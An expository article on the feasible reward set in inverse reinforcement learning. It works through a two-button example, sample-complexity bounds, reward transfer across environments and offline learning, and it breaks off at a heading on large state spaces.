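# The feasible reward set in inverse reinforcement learning

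## Why behaviour does not settle the reward, and the set of rewards that fit it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. IRL reverses this by starting from the behaviour and inferring the reward function.

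Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to say what they are trading off. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive but could not confidently write down the weights. A machine that worked out those weights from the driving could use them to plan on a road the driver never took, so they would be more useful than a copy of the driver's movements. The same reasoning applies to machines meant to learn human values from human behaviour.

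Behaviour does not settle the reward because many reward functions, usually infinitely many, make the same behaviour optimal. Since 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli, Marcello Restelli and co-authors, based at the Politecnico di Milano, have aimed to learn the whole set of these rewards, which they call the feasible reward set.

### States, policies, values

Most of this work uses a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a small example, an agent is either outside a door or inside it, and in both places it can press a red button or a green one. Outside, red moves the agent inside and green does nothing. Inside, neither button does anything.

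A policy is a rule that gives the action, or mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. The observed agent is called the expert because its policy is assumed to be optimal for its own reward. In the door example, the expert always presses red.

Later rewards count for less, so that the total reward over an endless future stays finite. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. Here γ = 0.5, so each step halves the weight. The value of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state on. Suppose a reward function P gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends inside and 0 for every step outside. The value of being inside is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. From outside, the expert gets no reward on the step when it presses red and is inside on the next, so the value of being outside is half of 2, or 1.

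The advantage of an action is what the agent gains or loses by taking it once instead of following the policy. If the agent presses green outside and then goes back to red, it gets 0 now and half of 1 later. That total of 0.5 is less than the 1 it would have got from red, so the advantage of green outside is −0.5. Inside, the advantage of green is 0 because both buttons give the same reward under P and lead to the same place. A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage, so pressing red is optimal for an agent that pursues P.

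### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They found a large set of them and called this problem degeneracy. The simplest example is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that Russell had pointed out the problem in 1998. It remains even when the learner knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

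Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, changes no decision in any environment. They distinguish this from "experimental unidentifiability", where two rewards create different incentives but behaviour in the one observed environment does not reveal the difference. This second kind matters to anyone who wants to use the reward in another environment.

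For two decades, most methods dealt with the ambiguity by adding a rule that picks one reward. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Abbeel and Ng built a maximum margin method on a similar idea, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or lane position. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Some mixture of the listed policies then performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, whatever they are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the method may not find those weights.

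Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the reward differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the probability that an agent takes a path grows exponentially with the path's reward. The reward weights are chosen so that the predicted paths match the demonstrator's average features, without adding other assumptions about the paths. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for a maximum margin method and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

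That success at prediction is weak evidence about what the drivers wanted, because predicting routes on the same road network requires only a reward that leads to similar driving. The preference for wide margins or high entropy comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, therefore set aside the choice of reward. They described an IRL algorithm as a function that takes a problem and returns one member of the feasible set, and then studied the set itself. A follow-up by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "postponing the reward selection". Ng and Russell had already characterised such a set in 2000, so the 2021 paper was new mainly in making the set the target of learning, which a learner can estimate from data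 more or less accurately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same formulation for several imperfect demonstrators. The choice of reward still has to be made, and later papers have proposed ways to make it, including Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025).

### Two descriptions of the set

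A reward function belongs to the feasible reward set if the expert's policy is optimal under it in the environment where the learner observed the expert. Metelli and colleagues describe the set's members in two equivalent ways.

The implicit description, which goes back to Ng and Russell, is a condition on the advantage of each action, measured against the expert's policy. In every state, a feasible reward must give the actions the expert takes an advantage of zero and all other actions an advantage of zero or less. If the other actions all have strictly negative advantages, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

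A test can reject a candidate but gives no recipe for producing one. The explicit description does. A reward r is feasible if and only if there are numbers ζ(s,a) ≥ 0, one for each state and action, and numbers V(s), one for each state and free to take any value, such that

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a)·1[expert never plays a in s] + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

The bracketed 1 equals one when the condition inside holds and zero otherwise. E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities under the transition model.

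The formula rearranges the definition of advantage. An agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the expert has an expected return of r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Subtracting V(s), the value of following the expert from the start, gives the advantage of a, so r(s,a) always equals the advantage plus V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]. Under the implicit test, the advantage is zero for the expert's own actions and some number −ζ, zero or below, for the rest. Conversely, for any choice of V and ζ, the resulting reward has V as the expert's value function and −ζ as the advantage of the unplayed actions.

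ζ measures how bad an unplayed action is, as a loss against doing what the expert does. Observation puts a floor of zero under it and no ceiling above. A person who never drives through a stop sign shows that stopping is at least as good, for them, as driving on. Whether driving on would be a slight annoyance or a horror, the stopping alone does not reveal.

The V terms are an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to give a learning agent extra guidance without changing what it should end up doing. The designer picks any function Φ of the states, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts, so over a whole run only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's total from that state shifts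 by this same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change. Setting Φ = −V gives the V terms in the formula.

The ζ part depends only on which actions the expert plays, while the V part depends on the transition model, through the average over next states, and not on the expert.

### The two buttons, worked through

Reward P gave 1 for each step inside. A second reward, Q, gives 1 for pressing the red button outside and 0 otherwise. An agent that pursues P aims to be inside, while one that pursues Q aims only to press that button, and where it ends up is irrelevant to its goal.

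| State and button | Reward P | Reward Q | P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Outside, green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside, red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inside, green | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under Q, the value of being inside is 0, since the agent gets no reward there, and the value of being outside is 1, since the agent gets a reward of 1 immediately. Pressing green outside delays that reward by one step, which halves its value, so green's advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the same as under P. Inside, green again has an advantage of 0, so both rewards pass the implicit test.

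The explicit formula also produces P and Q. Setting V(outside) = 1, V(inside) = 2, ζ(outside, green) = 0.5 and ζ(inside, green) = 0 gives P. The reward is 1 − 0.5·2 = 0 for pressing red outside, −0.5 + 1 − 0.5·1 = 0 for pressing green outside, and 2 − 0.5·2 = 1 for pressing either button inside. Changing only V(inside), from 2 to 0, gives Q. The reward for pressing red outside becomes 1 − 0 = 1, the reward for pressing green outside stays at 0, and the reward for pressing either button inside becomes 0.

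Since ζ is the same throughout, P and Q differ only by shaping. The potential that turns Q into P is Φ(outside) = 0 and Φ(inside) = −2. Entering adds 0.5·(−2) − 0 = −1, staying inside adds 0.5·(−2) + 2 = 1, and staying outside adds nothing, which matches the last column of the table. P rewards the agent repeatedly for being inside, whereas Q gives it a single reward for entering. At this discount rate, the discounted sum of the repeated rewards exactly equals the single reward.

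This world is small enough to write out its entire feasible set. Let a reward give w for red outside, x for green outside, y for red inside and z for green inside. For an expert that always presses red, the value inside is 2y and the value outside is w + y. The test then comes down to two inequalities:

z ≤ y and x ≤ (w + y)/2

Any four numbers that satisfy these inequalities form a feasible reward. The zero reward qualifies. So does a reward of −100 for green outside and zero elsewhere, which has V = 0 in both states and ζ(outside, green) = 100; that agent presses red to avoid the penalty for green. The set is unbounded, since multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another. An expert that takes only one action in each state yields only inequalities, and here they do not fix any of the four numbers or relate any two of them by an equation. If the expert had sometimes pressed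 green inside as well, both buttons there would need zero advantage, and z would have to equal y.

### Why watching for longer does not separate P from Q

Suppose a learner records this expert for a year. Each entry contains a state, a button press and the state that followed. The expert's policy sets the probability of the press, and the transition model sets the probability of the next state. The reward affects the record only through the policy, and the policy that always presses red is optimal under both P and Q. A record of any length is therefore equally probable whether the expert pursues P or Q. Longer records help a learner who starts out not knowing the policy or the transition model to estimate the feasible set more accurately, but the true set contains both P and Q. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and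 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards induce the same expert behaviour, no amount of demonstrations can distinguish them.

An agent that made mistakes would reveal somewhat more about its reward. In the common Boltzmann-rational model, the agent chooses each action with a probability that falls exponentially as the action's advantage decreases, so its mistakes carry information about ζ. With a moderate level of noise, an agent outside the door might press red 73% of the time under P, while an agent facing the penalty of 100 would practically never press green. If the learner knows how noisy the agent is, it can infer the size of the loss from the action frequencies. But the figure under Q is also 73%, because P and Q assign the same advantage to every action. Skalse and colleagues proved that the Boltzmann-rational policy does not determine potential shaping at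 all, and the same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, a later relative of Ziebart's model. The learner needs a different environment to tell P from Q, such as one with the buttons rewired so that the best press under P is no longer the best under Q.

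## 2021: estimating the set from samples and using a reward in a new environment

Computing the feasible set of the two-button world required knowing exactly what the expert does and where each button leads. A learner usually has to estimate both from a limited number of observations, so the set it computes is also an estimate. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues asked how far this estimate can be from the true set, and how much the error can hurt the performance of an agent that uses one of the rewards in a new environment. The learner watches the expert in a source environment, and the agent then uses the reward in a target environment, where the same actions may have different effects.

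### How estimation errors change the reward

The explicit formula builds every feasible reward from a value V for each state and a loss ζ for each unplayed action. Take any reward r in the true set, keep its V and ζ, and put the estimated policy and transition model into the formula in place of the true ones. The result is a reward r̂ in the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues proved that in each state s and for each action a, r̂ differs from r by at most

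ζ(s,a)·1[learner wrongly believes the expert plays a in s] + γ|(p − p̂)V|(s,a)

Here p is the true transition model, p̂ is the estimated one, and (p − p̂)V is the difference between the average values of the next state under the two models.

Suppose the learner estimates from a faulty log that the red button outside works nine times in ten, when it always works. Under reward P, being outside is worth 1 and being inside is worth 2. The learner therefore calculates the average value after pressing red as 0.9·2 + 0.1·1 = 1.9 instead of 2. The reward for red becomes 1 − 0.5·1.9 = 0.05 instead of 0. The same mistake changes Q's reward for red from 1 to 0.95.

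Misjudging the policy can cause larger errors in the reward. If the learner wrongly estimates that the expert sometimes presses green outside, it has to treat green as optimal there. This raises the reward for green from 0 to 0.5 under P, and shifts it by 100 under the reward that penalises green by 100. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one observation per state reveals the whole policy, so such mistakes are easy to avoid. If the expert mixes actions, one observed action per state is still enough to ensure that every true reward has an estimated reward near it. However, ensuring that every estimated reward has a true reward near it requires seeing every action the expert uses.

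The effect of a reward error in the target environment depends on where the agent goes. Metelli and colleagues measure this effect with optimal Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The Q-values under r and r̂ differ by at most the discounted sum of the reward errors along the paths of the optimal policies for the two rewards. An error in a state that neither policy visits adds nothing to this sum. At worst, the agent meets the error at every step, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ′), where γ′ is the target's discount factor. Acting on the wrong Q-values can multiply the loss by a further 2/(1 − γ′). With γ′ = 0.5, the error of 0.05 can change the Q-values by at most 0.1 and reduce the agent's expected total reward by at most 0.4.

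### How many samples are enough

For their sample bounds, Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner has a generative model of the source environment, which lets it choose any state and action and observe the expert's action in that state and a sampled next state. They also assume that the expert is deterministic, that both environments have the same states and actions, and that the learner knows the target's transition model and discount factor.

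Their accuracy criterion uses one reference reward from each set. One is a reward r in the true set, such as the expert's own. The other is a reward r̃ in the estimated set, such as the one an IRL algorithm picks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set must contain a reward whose optimal Q-values in the target are within ε of r's, and the true set must contain one whose Q-values are within ε of r̃'s. A learner that returned every possible reward would pass the test for r, which is why the criterion tests r̃ as well. (The 2023 follow-up compares whole sets instead.)

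The criterion does not require r̃ to be close to r. P and Q both belong to the true set, so a learner that returns exactly Q meets the criterion even if the expert pursues P.

The simplest way to meet the criterion is uniform sampling. The learner asks for equally many samples of every state and action, updates an error bound for each pair, and stops once the largest bound divided by 1 − γ′ is no more than ε. Metelli and colleagues proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples this takes is at most

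γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and R is the largest reward in absolute size. To their knowledge, it was the first sample complexity bound for IRL.

Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, but the discount factors can matter far more. The part of the bound that depends on them is 4 when both are 0.5 and about 98 million when both are 0.99. Over a long horizon, the values V are larger, which magnifies every error in the transition model, and the resulting reward errors accumulate over more steps in the target environment.

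For ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model, the known minimum number of samples grows with the third power of 1/(1 − γ). The IRL bound grows with the fourth power when the two discount factors are equal. Metelli and colleagues could not say whether their bound was tight, or whether IRL is inherently harder than reinforcement learning.

Uniform sampling gives every action the same number of samples, even those that no competent agent would take in the target. TRAVEL (Transferable Reward Active IRL) directs samples to where errors would matter. In each round, an IRL algorithm of the user's choice picks a reward from the current estimated set. TRAVEL then considers all policies that are nearly optimal for that reward in the target, and divides the next batch of samples to minimise the largest total error along any of these policies' paths. The worse an action is in the target,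 the fewer samples it needs, and the bound on samples for each state-action pair is never above the bound for uniform sampling. Large batches make TRAVEL behave much like uniform sampling, while small ones target the samples better but take more rounds of computation.

### The experiments

Metelli and colleagues first compared TRAVEL with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's policy without inferring a reward. The source and target environments were 3×3 grids with an obstacle in the central cell. The obstacle bounced the agent back with probability 0.8 in the source and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the targets, and otherwise let it through. The agent should go straight through if it can pass freely and walk around if it always bounces back. Cloning worked when the target matched the source and got worse as the two diverged. TRAVEL led to an optimal policy when combined with a rule that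 picks the reward with the largest gap between the expert's actions and the rest.

One experiment compared the sampling strategies on a chain of six states with ten actions. Uniform sampling seemed to do better with few samples, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples uniform sampling needed.

The last experiment ran TRAVEL on 200 randomly generated environments with four rules for choosing a reward: largest gap, maximum entropy, Abbeel and Ng's linear method, and a random pick from the estimated set. Random picks improved as data accumulated, but their error was harder to bring close to zero than that of the other three rules, so the choice of reward still mattered after the set had been estimated.

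All the experiments used rewards that depend only on the state. In the two-button world, this restriction would allow P and exclude Q, which rewards a particular press. The only remaining condition would be that the reward for being inside is at least as high as the reward for being outside. Unless the two are equal, an agent with such a reward will go inside however the buttons are wired. The experiments therefore tested transfer under favourable conditions.

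### When the target changes what a reward means

Suppose an electrician swaps the buttons, so that green now moves the agent inside and red does nothing. The table gives the total discounted reward for an agent that starts outside and always presses the same button.

| Reward | Original, always red | Original, always green | Rewired, always red | Rewired, always green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
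| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent should now press green under P, but under Q it should press red forever, because each press gives a reward of 1 and no longer takes the agent away from the button. If the expert wants to be inside but the learner has chosen Q, the agent stays outside pressing red.

Metelli and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target, meaning that what the expert would do in the target is optimal under that reward. The example with the rewired buttons violates this assumption whether the expert pursues P or Q, because the optimal press under each is suboptimal under the other.

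The 2021 paper calls the assumption "unavoidable" in its setting, because neither the size of ζ nor what the expert would do in the target environment can be learned from the source environment. It mentions two alternatives that it does not pursue: observing the agent in several environments, or assuming that the agent chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its Q-values.

The learner has to assume something, but this assumption rules out even tiny changes to the environment. For example, suppose the reward is 0 for red outside, 0.5 for green outside and 1 for either button inside. With the original wiring, staying outside and going inside are both worth exactly 1, so the expert's policy is optimal and the reward is feasible. If the red button fails once in a thousand presses, pressing red is worth slightly less than 1, so an agent with this reward stays outside forever,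 although an expert that pursues P would still press red. More generally, the assumption means that any reward that makes an agent indifferent between all policies in the source must do the same in the target, because the negative of such a reward is also feasible and the expert's target policy would have to be optimal under both.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for rewards that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The result requires that the model of behaviour (the assumed link between a reward and what the agent does) gives the same predictions when a reward is spread differently over the possible next states but keeps the same average under the source's transition model. This condition holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy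 agents. When it holds, and the target's transition model differs at all from the source's, observing behaviour in the source cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in the target.

The paper's example is a slippery grid, where an agent that moves right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. One reward might give 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for either diagonal, while another might give −1 and 2. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same under either. On a grid that is not slippery, moving right gives 3 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

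Skalse and Abate also measured the disagreement with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how differently they rank policies. However small the change in dynamics, the rewards that fit the source behaviour include some at distance 1 from each other in the target. They proved a similar result for a changed discount factor. These are worst-case results over all rewards. A learner that looks for simple rewards may have a much better chance, but this relies on the assumption that the true reward is probably simple.

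Another response is to fix the missing information by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for transfer from one source to one target. They pick a single reward by specifying its average in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy, and they bound the error and the loss in the target. Their method estimates the source and target quantities together, which removes the leading effect of errors in the source.

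This solves the statistical problem once the user has specified the reward averages. If the anchor policy always presses green and the user sets its reward to 0 in both states, the rule rejects P and accepts Q. If the user instead sets it to 0 outside and 1 inside, the rule accepts P and rejects Q, even though the demonstrations are the same.

### Watching experts under different dynamics

New evidence requires a new environment. Suppose the learner also sees the expert always press green after the rewiring. With w and x for the rewards of red and green outside, and y and z for red and green inside, the rewards that fit both observations satisfy

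y = z, w ≤ (x + y)/2 and x ≤ (w + y)/2

P satisfies these conditions. Q does not, and neither does the −100 penalty for pressing green, which explained the original behaviour. But the set is still infinite and still contains the zero reward.

An expert reveals more about its reward when its randomness follows a known rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, and how often it takes each one determines the reward up to potential shaping. Earlier work, including that of Cao and colleagues, had shown that two such experts with the same reward can determine it up to a constant if the only shaping changes their two environments share are constants. The original and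 rewired buttons meet this condition.

That result requires perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how it can fail with finite data. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and almost none in the other, so both experts look nearly optimal even under the opposite reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent that optimizes the opposite reward gets a return about 4.81 below the best possible under the true reward.

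They therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle θ between the sets of shaping changes that each allows. If both experts come within ε̂ of the optimum under the learned reward, the loss from using that reward in any environment with the same states and actions is at most ε̂/(ησ·sin²(θ/2)), where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. With the usual entropy bonus, these constants can make the guarantee very weak. For rewards of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus weight of 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee also weakens as the expert becomes less random. In a gridworld experiment, they learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. The reward transferred better to a south wind when stronger winds made the two experts' environments differ more.

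Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close enough to the source. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's impossibility theorem because that theorem puts no upper limit on rewards. A slight change in dynamics can then matter if the rewards on the affected transitions are very large. The transfer result assumes that rewards are bounded and do not depend on the next state, and that the expert acts with some randomness. For fully optimal experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without restricting the possible rewards or making an assumption like the one from 2021.

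If different environments are useful, a learner should choose them well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner select the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. In a robotics lab, for example, changing an object's friction or mass may cost less than paying a skilled operator for each demonstration. Giorgia Ramponi co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one.

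The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. It first cycles through the available environments until its reward estimate is reliable, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. After the initial cycling, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

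Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with rewards at three goals. The guarantee does not cover the version without the warm-up, but that version needed only 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. In those mazes the expert moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the non-goal cells.

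They also ran a test on randomly generated environments whose dynamics differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 for active selection without the warm-up, 0.196 for cycling, 0.244 for IRL in a single environment and 0.200 for behavioural cloning from a single environment. IRL in a single environment therefore did worse than cloning in this test, whereas IRL had done better than cloning in the 2021 gridworld.

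When the target environment is not one where the expert can demonstrate, the guarantee of Villin and colleagues includes an error that no number of demonstrations can remove. This error comes from features of the reward that affect behaviour in the target but in none of the available environments. A system that learns human values from behaviour would face the same error in any situation where the right choice depends on preferences people have never had a chance to act on.

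## 2022 to 2024: how much data the whole set needs, and where the approach stops scaling

The 2021 paper left open whether IRL needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the question was still open when Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) took it up in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Answering it requires a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs, and an algorithm that comes close to that bound. In 2022, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi introduced AceIRL, which needs no generative model because it explores by moving through the environment from a starting state, but they gave no lower bound. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved one for learning the whole feasible set.

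They replaced discounting with a finite horizon, so the task ends after H steps. The reward, the expert's policy and the transition model may all change from step to step. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The explicit formula for the set has the same form, except that γ is gone and every quantity has a step number.

### Comparing whole sets

The 2021 criterion compared one reference reward from each set with the other set, while the 2023 criterion covers every reward in both. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them for any state, action and step. For each reward in either set, the 2023 criterion takes the distance to the closest reward in the other set. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets.

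Covering every reward takes more data than covering one. Suppose an action can lead to any of 100 states, and the learner's estimates of their probabilities are each slightly too high or too low. For a reward chosen in advance, these errors largely cancel when the learner averages V over the next states. But the feasible set also contains rewards for which V is high where the estimates are too high and low where they are too low, so the errors add up. The learner therefore has to estimate the whole distribution accurately, rather than one average.

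If the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, every reward in one set has a close counterpart in the other. An agent that optimises the counterpart loses at most 2Hε of total reward under the original, where H is the number of steps. With 12 steps and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 2.4, and total reward can range from −12 to 12.

### When a small error changes the set completely

Learning the set from samples is only possible if a nearly correct estimate of the environment and the expert leads to a nearly correct set. Metelli and colleagues proved that it does when the only restriction on rewards is that they lie between −1 and 1. The Hausdorff distance is then at most

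2ρ/(1 + ρ)

ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the error multiplied by the number of steps left. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action. How often the expert plays it doesn't otherwise affect the error.

The proof starts as in 2021, by keeping a reward's V and ζ and inserting the estimated policy and transition model. The resulting reward can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so the proof divides it by a number slightly above 1, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

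This continuity can disappear when the learner restricts the rewards further. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, each of which leads to a left or a right room. The first button leads left with probability 0.501 and the second with probability 0.5. The expert presses the first. If the reward depends only on the room, this choice implies that the left room is at least as good as the right one. A learner who estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501 concludes the opposite. The true set contains the reward that gives 1 for left and −1 for right. The closest reward in the estimated set gives 0 for both, so the distance is 1. It stays at 1 however close the true and estimated probabilities for the first button are, as long as they lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

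If the reward may also depend on the button, the learner can keep the rooms' rewards at 1 and −1. Raising the reward for the first button by 0.001 and lowering it for the second by 0.001 is enough to make the expert's choice optimal again.

State-only rewards are common. Abbeel and Ng used them, and so did the 2021 experiments. Restricting rewards to depend only on state can remove some ambiguity, but it can also make the feasible set depend on differences too small to measure.

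Requiring the reward to be the same at every step causes a similar problem. In one example, the expert changes its action between the first and second steps, and the true and estimated sets remain at least 1/4 apart no matter how small the estimation error is.

Requiring the expert's action to win by a fixed margin can leave no rewards in the feasible set. Suppose the agent in the example with the two rooms stays in its room for 11 more steps and collects the room's reward each time. The first button can then beat the second by up to 2.022, with 2 coming from the rewards for pressing the buttons and 0.022 from the rooms. If a learner estimates that both buttons lead left half the time, the margin under that estimate is at most 2. With a required margin of 2.01, the true set contains rewards but the estimated set is empty.

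### The lower bound and an algorithm that matches it

Without such restrictions, Metelli and colleagues proved that on some problems any algorithm that estimates the set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

If the transition model is the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

The log(1/δ) term comes from problems in which one action may differ slightly from the others. The expert always plays the same action. Every action leads with equal probability to a good or a bad state, where the agent then stays, except that in one state and at one step, one action may be slightly more likely to lead to the good state. If it is, some reward functions must give the expert's action a larger reward to keep it optimal. The agent collects the good state's reward for up to H steps, so a probability difference of order ε/H already matters,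 and detecting it takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. The learner has to check for this difference at every state, action and step, which multiplies the number of samples by SAH.

The S term comes from problems in which each action can lead to many states with almost equal probability. Every action other than the expert's makes some next states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The number of possible such patterns grows exponentially with the number of states, and the rewards that fit the expert depend on the pattern. The learner therefore has to identify nearly all of the pattern for each action, which takes a number of samples proportional to S.

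The upper bound comes from US-IRL (UniformSampling-IRL), which adapts the 2021 uniform sampling strategy to the new criterion. Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 12 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 29,000 samples and the upper bound is about 7.3 billion. The proof of the S term assumes at least 16 states and 131 steps, so the proven lower bound for a problem this small is only about 15,500. The bounds "match" in the sense that both change in nearly the same way when the problem grows or the accuracy requirement changes, so a practitioner can't use the match to decide how many samples to collect. US-IRL would take billions of samples in any environment of this size, however simple, because its stopping rule depends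 only on the number of samples.

Both bounds assume that the learner knows the expert's policy. That policy is harder to determine when the expert chooses actions randomly and plays some of them rarely. An action played 1% of the time requires on the order of 100 times log(1/δ) observations per state and step. If there is no minimum frequency for the actions the expert plays, no fixed number of observations is enough.

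### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a generative model can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Records of human behaviour rarely allow this, because they don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied what a learner can recover from such records. They first relaxed the definition of the set so that the expert has to be optimal only from the starting state, not in states it never reaches. Even then, the set depends on the effects of actions that may never appear in the data. More data of the same kind does not reveal those effects, so the learner cannot recover the set exactly.

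A learner can estimate two other sets, one contained in the true feasible set and one containing it. The smaller set holds the rewards that fit the expert's behavior under every transition model consistent with the data, and the larger holds those that fit under at least one. Lazzati and colleagues proved that these are the tightest such sets that can be learned from the data.

In the two-button world, suppose the learner has only seen the expert press red. If we change reward P so that pressing green outside gives 0.3 instead of 0, red is still optimal because green leaves the agent outside. But the learner has never seen what green does. If green also moved the agent inside, it would be the better choice, so the smaller set excludes this reward. If we instead change reward Q so that pressing green outside gives 0.8, the reward does not fit the expert, because pressing green once and then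 red gives 1.3 in total, compared with 1 for pressing red immediately. But if green led inside, the total would be only 0.8, so the larger set includes this reward.

The IRLO algorithm estimates both sets from the data. PIRLO adds a safety margin for estimation errors, so that with high probability the smaller estimated set lies inside the true set and the larger one contains it. PIRLO can then classify a reward proposed by another IRL method as feasible, infeasible or undecided. The safety margin adds a term that grows as H⁶ to the amount of data required.

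If a dataset contains only a deterministic expert's behaviour, every reward function in the smaller set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, which Lazzati and colleagues call a "bitter lesson". The learner can therefore never confirm that the expert chose a less rewarding action now for a later benefit, as people do when they visit the dentist. Confirming this requires data on what the alternatives lead to, for example from another agent that explores more widely.

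Zhao and colleagues instead learn the function that turns each choice of V and ζ into a reward, and compare the true and estimated rewards for the same V and ζ. This comparison is at least as demanding as the Hausdorff distance, which compares each reward with the closest one in the other set. It also avoids a weakness they found in AceIRL's measure of error, which can be zero for two problems even when their rewards differ substantially.

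Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with a larger penalty where data are scarce. With high probability, the estimate is never higher than the true reward for the same V and ζ. This keeps an agent from choosing an action only because the learner overestimated its reward. The number of recorded episodes needed to cover all V and ζ grows at most as H⁴S²C/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how poorly the data cover the policy used to judge the rewards. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which likewise grows as S² when there are at least as many actions as states.

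They conclude that in this setting IRL is not much harder than standard offline reinforcement learning. Lazzati and colleagues object that the guarantee is useful only if the policy that produced the data is close enough to the expert's. They argue that a learner who has seen the expert's actions can always construct at least one reward that fits, by assigning 0 to those actions and −1 to all others. That reward is safe, but an agent that maximizes it only copies the expert.

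### Large state spaces

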